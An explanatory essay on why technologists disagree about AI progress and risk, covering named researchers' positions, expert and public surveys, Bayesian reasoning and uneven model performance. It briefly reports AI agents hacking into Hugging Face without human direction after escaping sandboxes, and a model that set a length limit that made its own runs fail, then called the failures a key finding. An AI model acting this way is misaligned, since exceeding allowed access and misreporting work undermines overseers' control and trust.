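# Why technologists disagree about AI progress and risk, and why claims about new technology are hard to test

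## What technologists disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or proving a theorem. Most of the AI systems in the news today use large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Companies then train these models further to solve problems and follow instructions, and increasingly run them as agents, which work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who build, study and write about software have disagreed sharply about what this technology can do and where it will lead.

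Even leading AI researchers disagree about the risks. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's systems. Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, reports that Hinton now warns of catastrophe, even extinction. Wright calls LeCun the "anti Hinton". Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned.

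Much of the public argument runs four questions together:

1. What can AI do now?
2. How fast is it improving?
3. How soon will it change the economy?
4. Could it cause a catastrophe?

Technologists disagree about capability, meaning what a system can do when someone uses it well. Those who agree about capability can still disagree about how fast it will improve, since a system that impresses today may be near the limit of its method. They also disagree about economic effects, which depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday work and institutions. A hospital may wait years to adopt a program that already reads scans well, because someone has to rewrite the procedures, settle who is liable and retrain the staff. Another disagreement is about the risk of catastrophe. The gravest kind is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does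 not recover. Its likelihood depends partly on what very capable machines would aim at and whether people could stop them.

The answers constrain one another a little. Anyone who expects machines to overpower humanity must expect them to become far more capable than they are now. But they can still think poorly of present systems and hold any view of next year's productivity figures.

An older dispute shows the problem with treating AI's capability and its danger as one question. The journalist Casey Newton sorted the disputants into two camps, one holding that AI "is fake and sucks" and the other that it "is real and dangerous". In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Karpf replied that he and other critics consider AI real, and dangerous because it does not work as advertised. His example is ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector on which police departments spent millions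 although its error rate never fell far enough for them to rely on it. Newton's camps paired a high opinion of the technology with a high estimate of its danger, so Karpf fit in neither. It is safer to reserve "concerned" for people who give catastrophe a high probability and "skeptical" for those who give it a low one, and to describe doubt about capability separately.

### The state of AI in December 2026

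People who formed opinions about AI two or three years ago now have to account for its progress in mathematics, which has exceeded almost everyone's expectations. De Toffoli and Duede trace this progress in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, one of seven problems that carry a million-dollar prize, and in October it released solutions to hundreds of other open questions. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

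That proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and volunteers verified it in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the result. De Toffoli and Duede still call it an empty triumph, because they think a proof should give people insight that they can share. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics and does not change the fact that the theorem is true.

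Models have done much worse on ordinary professional work. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, one model set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including newer ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard.

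Results on paid freelance projects are similar. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges rated 15.8% of the projects by Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Anthropic's current model, as at least as good as a paid professional's. When the test first came out, the best agent scored 2.5%. People will focus on the low score or the sixfold rise depending on whether they want to know what AI can do now or how fast it is improving.

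### Who holds which view

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, hold the bleakest position. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They don't predict when such an AI will be built, and are much more certain of the outcome than of the timing. Yudkowsky did take the Riemann proof as a sign that it may come soon. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he likened the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet fit for weapons but comes from a process that may generalize.

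The 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, shares much of this fear but gives dates, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved both later and earlier. In the scenario, AI agents build ever smarter versions of themselves, and in one ending they kill everyone by mid-2030. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a later revision that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers shifting from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed.

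In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) went further, forecasting that 2027 will probably bring automated researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, although the forecasters urge the industry to do so. The milestones differ between forecasts, so their dates do not form a single series. The November change also relies heavily on one estimate, by the evaluation group METR, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3.

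Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also think that AI is progressing fast and that the danger is real, but they are still building it. Both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei also wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. The hope and the fear are consistent because both follow from the same high estimate of what AI will be able to do.

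In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen predicts that AI will bring faster economic growth and better medicine. He dismisses the idea that AI will decide to kill people as a category error, arguing that a machine is not alive and doesn't want anything.

LeCun reaches the same reassuring conclusion for nearly opposite reasons. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he thinks large language models are a dead end and left Meta to build "world models", systems meant to grasp their surroundings and predict what will happen next, at his startup AMI Labs. In Seoul in October he said that current AI, outside mathematics and software, mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He added that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤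 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. His exception for mathematics and software is a large one, because AI research consists largely of both.

LeCun is also untroubled by the accidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face without human direction. LeCun told Forlini that the cause was badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have contained the agents. Wright objects that LeCun's confidence assumes researchers understand their models, even though several of the models' abilities, including writing computer code, surprised them. Those surprises give some reason to doubt that researchers understand their models, but they do not show that better sandboxes would fail.

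Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think AI will be slow to spread into everyday use. Their 2025 essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades, and argues that people can keep AI under control by fairly ordinary means. They have since renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*, after the essay, and there they contrast their thesis with *AI 2027*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took a similar view in an interview that the newsletter *Understanding AI* discussed in 2025. He expected a "decade of agents" rather than a year of them, and gains that, like those from the computer, would be too spread out to find in the figures for economic output.

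Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, accepts that they sometimes perform extremely well but doubts their general capability. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but cautions against reading too much into it. Alpöge guided the work for months, and both he and Claude relied on Lean and on a library of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had built. Marcus compares the proof to the work of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that turned out to be of little use for anything else. Alpöge gives Claude more credit, writing in the announcement that Mowshowitz reprints that Claude "far outpaced me" near the finish. Marcus also considers current AI too untrustworthy for many uses and too unprofitable for the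 sums invested in it. He still worries about the risks, and in 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their largest systems for six months.

Marcus and Yudkowsky agree about the Riemann proof more than they appear to. Both believe that the method works where a machine can test the result. Marcus is thinking of biology, business and robotics, where such tests are hard to find, while Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where he believes they are available. If Yudkowsky is right about AI research, it matters less that Marcus is right about the other fields.

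The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna concede the least. In *The AI Con* (2025) they treat "AI" as a marketing term for programs that produce plausible text without understanding it, and predictions of doom and of paradise as two forms of the same sales talk. They worry about present harms, such as worse jobs and worse public services. Bender also co-wrote the 2021 paper that named language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase now used to mock the people who coined it. Aaronson (2026) used it ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but many readers missed the irony and scolded him for belittling the machines. A defender of the phrase can reply that a text generator paired with a strict checker may find proofs without understanding them. That may be true, but then we can no longer infer what the systems will be unable to do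 from their lack of understanding. Bender and Hanna's complaints about jobs and public services do not depend on whether the systems understand text.

### Falsifiability and Bayes' rule

Falsifiability, an idea from the philosophy of science, helps in judging claims like these. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a black swan would disprove it, while a horoscope that predicts a week of changes rules out nothing. Popper admired Einstein's theory of gravity because it predicted how far the sun would bend a star's light, and astronomers could have measured a different amount during the 1919 eclipse. A falsifiable theory may be true, and so may a claim that fails Popper's test. He meant the test to distinguish science from other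 kinds of thinking, not all of which he regarded as nonsense.

Few claims about the future are as clean as the one about swans. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance has not forbidden either outcome. For claims of this sort the better instrument is Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, which states how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In its odds form it reads:

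posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability that a person gives a claim before seeing the evidence. The prior odds are that probability divided by the probability that the claim is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

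Suppose a car will not start, and a mechanic thinks there is a 20% chance that the battery is dead. She then notices that the headlights are dim. If dim headlights occur in 80% of cars with a dead battery and 10% of cars with some other fault, the likelihood ratio is 8, and her odds rise from 1:4 to 2:1, or a probability of about 67%. Her colleague knows that the owner replaced the battery last month, so he starts from odds of 1:40. After he sees the same headlights, his odds rise only to 1:5, or about 17%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree because they started with different information.

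If dim headlights were equally common with every fault, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and neither mechanic should change their estimate. If a dead battery never left the headlights bright, seeing bright headlights would reduce the odds of a dead battery to zero. Popper's falsification is this extreme case of Bayes' rule.

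## How far apart the estimates are

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, and people who work on AI start with very different ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it below 1%, as Field notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Estimates from two well-known people don't show how everyone else's views are distributed, so several groups have run surveys. Their results depend a good deal on whom they asked and how.

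### The chance of catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts on AI and other threats and 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run world events. Participants forecast alone and then argued in teams, and the institute rewarded persuasive explanations as well as good forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median AI expert gave 12% and the median superforecaster about 2%.

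The gap does not show who is wrong. Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting questions that resolved fairly soon, and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100. The experts may know more about AI, but people who already fear a technology are more likely to choose a career studying its dangers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says both are possible and that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of such unlikely events.

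AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has put similar questions to a much broader group. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) analyzed the 2,778 responses. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents, chosen at random, saw a version limited to the next 100 years, and others saw one about people failing to control AI. The median answer was 10% for the version about losing control and 5% for the other two. Because such an outcome cannot be more likely to happen through loss of control than through AI advances of any kind, a difference between 5% and 10% in these surveys may mean very little.

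The differences between individuals are much larger. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, a 2026 study that asked 241 AI models the same question, also reports the spread of the human answers. Among the 1,321 researchers who saw the plain version of the question, the mean was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

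The average estimate depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. The audience's mean before the event was 50.5%, which the paper attributes partly to who chose to come. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

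Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 answered its survey. At least half of those who answered put the risk at 5% or more, but that is only about 7% of everyone contacted, so in principle the researchers who didn't answer could be almost entirely unconcerned. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presented the critics' case soon after the results appeared. In reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. People who had studied in Asia responded less often than others and gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their underrepresentation would raise the figure.

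The best evidence in the reply is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey because of it, so it is hard to attribute the overall median to worried volunteers. Some researchers may still have stayed away because they found the subject silly.

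The 5% figure may be misleading. In an experiment by the tournament's organizers, some respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts replies that a person who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and that the many answers of 10% or 50% are hard to explain as mistakes. This reply supports the claim that many researchers take the risk seriously well, but it supports the exact median less well. AI Impacts also concedes that it does not know how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction rather than other forms of disempowerment.

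AI researchers appear calmer about existential risk when asked what worries them most about AI. When O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 of them this question for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, only 3% put existential risk first. AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, says that only 4% of the researchers contacted responded. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports another survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. These results are compatible, because a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance, worry most about misinformation and still want the industry to slow down.

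AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Even these answers are two years old and predate the mathematical results of 2026.

### When machines will match people

Estimates of timing depend even more on the wording. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Most of the 69-year gap must therefore come from how people respond to the two descriptions.

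Even a single date such as 2047 depends on analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and they can do both in several defensible ways.

The estimated date can also change quickly. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the study, that the 2047 estimate was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's. The median estimate of existential risk hardly changed over the same year, so many researchers must not have seen an earlier arrival as a reason for greater alarm.

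A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked about the method instead of the date. In its 2025 report, 76% of 475 respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. A researcher who expects someone to invent a better method by 2030 would have answered with the majority, so the result doesn't mean that AGI is far away, although people often quote it as if it did. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" covers the extra training in problem-solving that companies have since added to language models.

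Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which can track how opinions change. It regularly questions more than 300 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. In that wave, AGI meant a system on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor.

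The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. The "if" is easy to lose. Half of 80% is 40%, so these figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance does not pass 50% until the late 2050s. (Combining medians in this way is rough, but it shows the size of the effect.)

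Superforecasters gave almost the same answers as experts, with a date of 2047. The gap between the two groups on AI's overall importance has also halved. The institute asked both to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

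Experts also differ widely among themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a LEAP question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability at 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof resolved the question within about a year.

One LEAP result became well known in a form the survey did not support. The institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days. The institute first reported that experts gave this scenario a 23% chance. Critics noticed that it had instead asked what percentage of the panelists would, in December 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality.

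The share of votes a forecaster predicts for a scenario differs from the probability she gives it, so two forecasters can predict the same share while disagreeing about the probability. Suppose one believes there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 95% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% to choose it if it doesn't, so her expected share is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%, or 23%. Another forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to exaggerate it and choose "rapid", so she enters the same number. The institute corrected its report in late 2025. Its AGI question in the eighth wave also concerns what panelists will say, but it asks for the probability that more than half of them will agree.

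### Experts and the public

In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 other adults in the United States. In its April 2025 report, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

Other surveys have also found experts more hopeful than the public, but with very different numbers. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compares its results with Pew's, found that only 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public took a favorable view of AI's long-term impact. In LEAP's eighth wave, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. LEAP's experts closely match Pew's, but its public is more than twice as hopeful. One likely reason is that LEAP's public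 consists largely of people who had been especially active in earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the national population, but weighting by characteristics such as age cannot correct for an unusual interest in forecasting.

These figures measure hope and should not be used as estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI will probably cure diseases but has a 10% chance of killing everyone could honestly tell Pew that its effect will be positive.

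### Tools and agents

Severin Field surveyed people with experience in machine learning about the beliefs that accompany these estimates. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and 111 took part. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For this survey, AGI meant AI that does better scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

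Respondents who thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. Field calls this the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. Under the opposing perspective, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and gain control, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who leaned toward the tool view generally wanted AGI sooner.

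Field presents these perspectives as two distinct worldviews, but his evidence is a set of correlations between beliefs. He counted any correlation of 0.25 or more as a link, and at 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people must also have held a mixture of the two views, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, which means at least a fifth agreed with both.

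The average answers differed by occupation:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
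| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differed widely from everyone else on whether the risks are overstated and whether people can turn an AI off. They were much closer to the others on whether AIs will develop a drive to survive, which suggests that the sharper disagreement is about control. But the averages are based on only seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry. Moving one safety researcher from one end of the scale to the other would shift the group's average by more than half a point. Most of the seven came from the Cambridge fellowship in AI safety where Field did the study.

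Field also tested how well people knew the ideas of AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another was scalable oversight, or ways of supervising systems that become more capable than people. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field infers that skepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it.

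His data do not establish that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The cause could run the other way, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers. A person's job could also explain both. Safety researchers know these terms and reject the skeptical statements, so including even a few of them would create a correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. Recognizing a term is also different from understanding the idea, since 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge even though most barely knew the name of the argument for them.

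Field's own experiment is a better test of cause and effect. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned of dangers from technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterward, but not by enough to rule out chance. This counts a little against the idea that people are calm because they are uninformed. Still, only 87 people got past the reading, and people learn much less from an excerpt that takes under five minutes to read than from studying a field.

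Skeptics likewise attribute the other side's fear to misunderstanding. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016 how far concerns about AI rest on misunderstandings of AI research, and Grace (2017) reports that most of the 118 who answered thought they largely do. Many explained that current systems were narrow and that nobody knew how to build a general one. Field's data weakly support this explanation too, because the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. But weak correlations like these don't prove that ignorance causes either alarm or unconcern.

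### How much of the spread remains

Much of the difference between the headline numbers comes from who was surveyed and how the questions were worded. The Harvard audience's 50% and the safety leaders' 25% don't represent what AI researchers in general believe, and the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" can change a forecast by decades. Experts are more hopeful than the public in all three comparisons, but the gap ranges from about 16 to 39 percentage points.

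The disagreement among people who answered the same question in the same survey is much harder to explain away. The 1,321 researchers in the AI Impacts survey all read the same wording, although they may have pictured different disasters. A better response rate might change how many answers fall at each end, but some researchers would still have answered 0% and others 70%. Suppose the people who wrote 0% meant 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. An answer of 70% means odds of 7 to 3, about 230 times as high. If two people started with the same prior, one would need evidence nearly 30 times as strong as the mechanic's dim headlights to end up that far from the other.

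Careless guessing probably explains some of the spread in the estimates, but the answers are not random. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact after nine months, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, though a point is a fairly wide margin on that scale.

Profession explains little of the disagreement. Across LEAP's first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. It found statistically significant differences in 32, where chance would produce about 20. People within each of these groups disagree far more than the groups differ from one another. LEAP does not report separately on safety researchers, the one occupation that differed clearly from the rest in Field's table.

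## How access, task and timing shape what people see AI do

One proposed cause of the spread of views is that people have been using different AI systems. Someone who tried a free chatbot last year and caught it inventing a book title may describe AI as a toy. A programmer who gives an agent a long job and finds it finished after lunch will describe something much more powerful. Both descriptions can be honest and accurate. These differences in experience arise as easily within a profession as between professions, which may help explain why profession accounted for so little of the disagreement in LEAP.

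### Karpathy's argument

Andrej Karpathy argued for this explanation in an April 2026 post, part of which the programmer Simon Willison reprinted on his blog. Karpathy began with access, writing that many people tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point in 2025, laughed at its mistakes and have judged AI by it ever since. He considers free and outdated models a poor guide to what the paid agents of 2026 can do.

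Karpathy also argued that what people see AI do depends on the work they use it for. Someone who paid $200 a month for the best models but used them for search, writing and advice would have missed most of the recent progress, which came in programming, mathematics and research. He said the people most impressed by AI both pay for the strongest agents and use them professionally on technical problems. He thought they and the people who laugh at the free models were talking past each other.

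He attributes the uneven progress to how companies train the models. After a model has learned to predict text, they improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For code, the scoring program can be a set of unit tests, which check whether the software does what it should. They return a pass or a fail in seconds, without anyone reading the code. No comparable test exists for an essay or a piece of advice. Karpathy had explained in November 2025 that for this training to work, the model must be able to start over, make a great many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each one.

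Another reason he gave is that technical work is worth more to business customers, so the companies assign more staff to improving it. If everyday abilities lag because the companies neglect them, a company could fix that by reassigning staff, but if the cause is that no program can reliably tell good advice from bad, someone has to solve that problem first.

Karpathy illustrated the gap with two OpenAI products. The company's voice assistant gets trivial questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, while its best coding agent can spend an hour restructuring an entire code base, or find and exploit security holes. Willison added that the voice assistant runs on a much older and weaker model, with a stated knowledge cutoff of April 2024. He thinks many users don't realize this because they assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest one.

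Willison's detail supports the point about access but makes the example weaker evidence about tasks. The assistant and the coding agent use models of different ages and get different kinds of questions, so the assistant's failure doesn't show whether the best models are also bad at everyday questions. Testing that requires giving the same model different kinds of work.

Karpathy's changes of mind show how quickly experience with AI goes out of date. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work", and that coding agents had been more hindrance than help on nanochat, his small language-model project. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". According to Ma (2026), in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, he noticed in December that the share of his code he wrote himself had fallen from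 80% to 20%, and by March he had hardly typed a line since. He doubted that ordinary people realized this had happened.

Karpathy was an expert with access to the best tools throughout, so better models probably account for most of his reversal. Some of it comes from how he defined "agent". Willison noticed that in October Karpathy used the word for something like an employee or an intern, a much higher standard than a program that writes and runs code. Still, a programmer who gave up on coding agents in October 2025 and one who first tried them in January 2026 could both have described them correctly.

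### The same model on different tasks

Researchers call this unevenness "jaggedness". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), uses the word for models that perform like experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, traces the term to a study co-written by Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship. One of her examples is an AI that ran a small shop for Anthropic's employees. It sometimes made up the address for payments, so the money never reached it. It also told a customer it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie, and it sold metal objects at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

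Mollick (2026) thinks the best models have mostly stopped making mistakes of that kind. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he describes using Anthropic's newest public model before its launch. He asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard with a knob and a few light-up keys into a game console. There were apparently no public instructions for doing this, but the model learned how to light the keys and detect turns of the knob by inspecting the code of the keyboard's two control apps. It produced six working games on the first try.

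Mollick also asked the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found no major errors in the research, but the first version was a joyless website for a 15-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. He isn't sure whether the problems came from the model's taste or his instructions.

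Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it tried to automate its own work. In the first round, in October, it gave six models 11 realistic tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues found that the models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's house style, with many samples to imitate, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a clean and simple one.

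In the November round, even the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability fell short of its standard for employees on every task, as Hong reports. Leading models also have different strengths, so people who each pay for one can come away with different impressions. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. (What such scores measure is a dispute of its own.)

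Models that fail every task on Epoch's test are more capable than that result suggests, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 made an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. Models will keep failing a test built this way even as the share of the work they can't do shrinks.

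Performance varies just as widely within AI research. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how well the company's agents performed on its own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. The agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Between March and October, the share of tasks they completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

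Suppose one researcher at OpenAI gives AI agents five monitoring jobs, another gives them five pieces of serving code to write, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The first researcher has about a 72% chance of seeing at least four successes, and the second has about a 63% chance of seeing at most one. Although they work in the same building with the same models, by the end of the week the first may be recommending agents to everyone and the second may have gone back to writing code by hand.

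These figures only partly support Karpathy's account of training. Serving code is software, and engineers can usually test whether it runs and how fast, so by his account agents should be good at it. The tasks may be hard for agents because they are unusually long or depend on details of OpenAI's systems that agents don't know. A checkable answer therefore doesn't guarantee success. The rates are also OpenAI's estimates for its own products, and researchers presumably give agents the jobs they think agents can manage.

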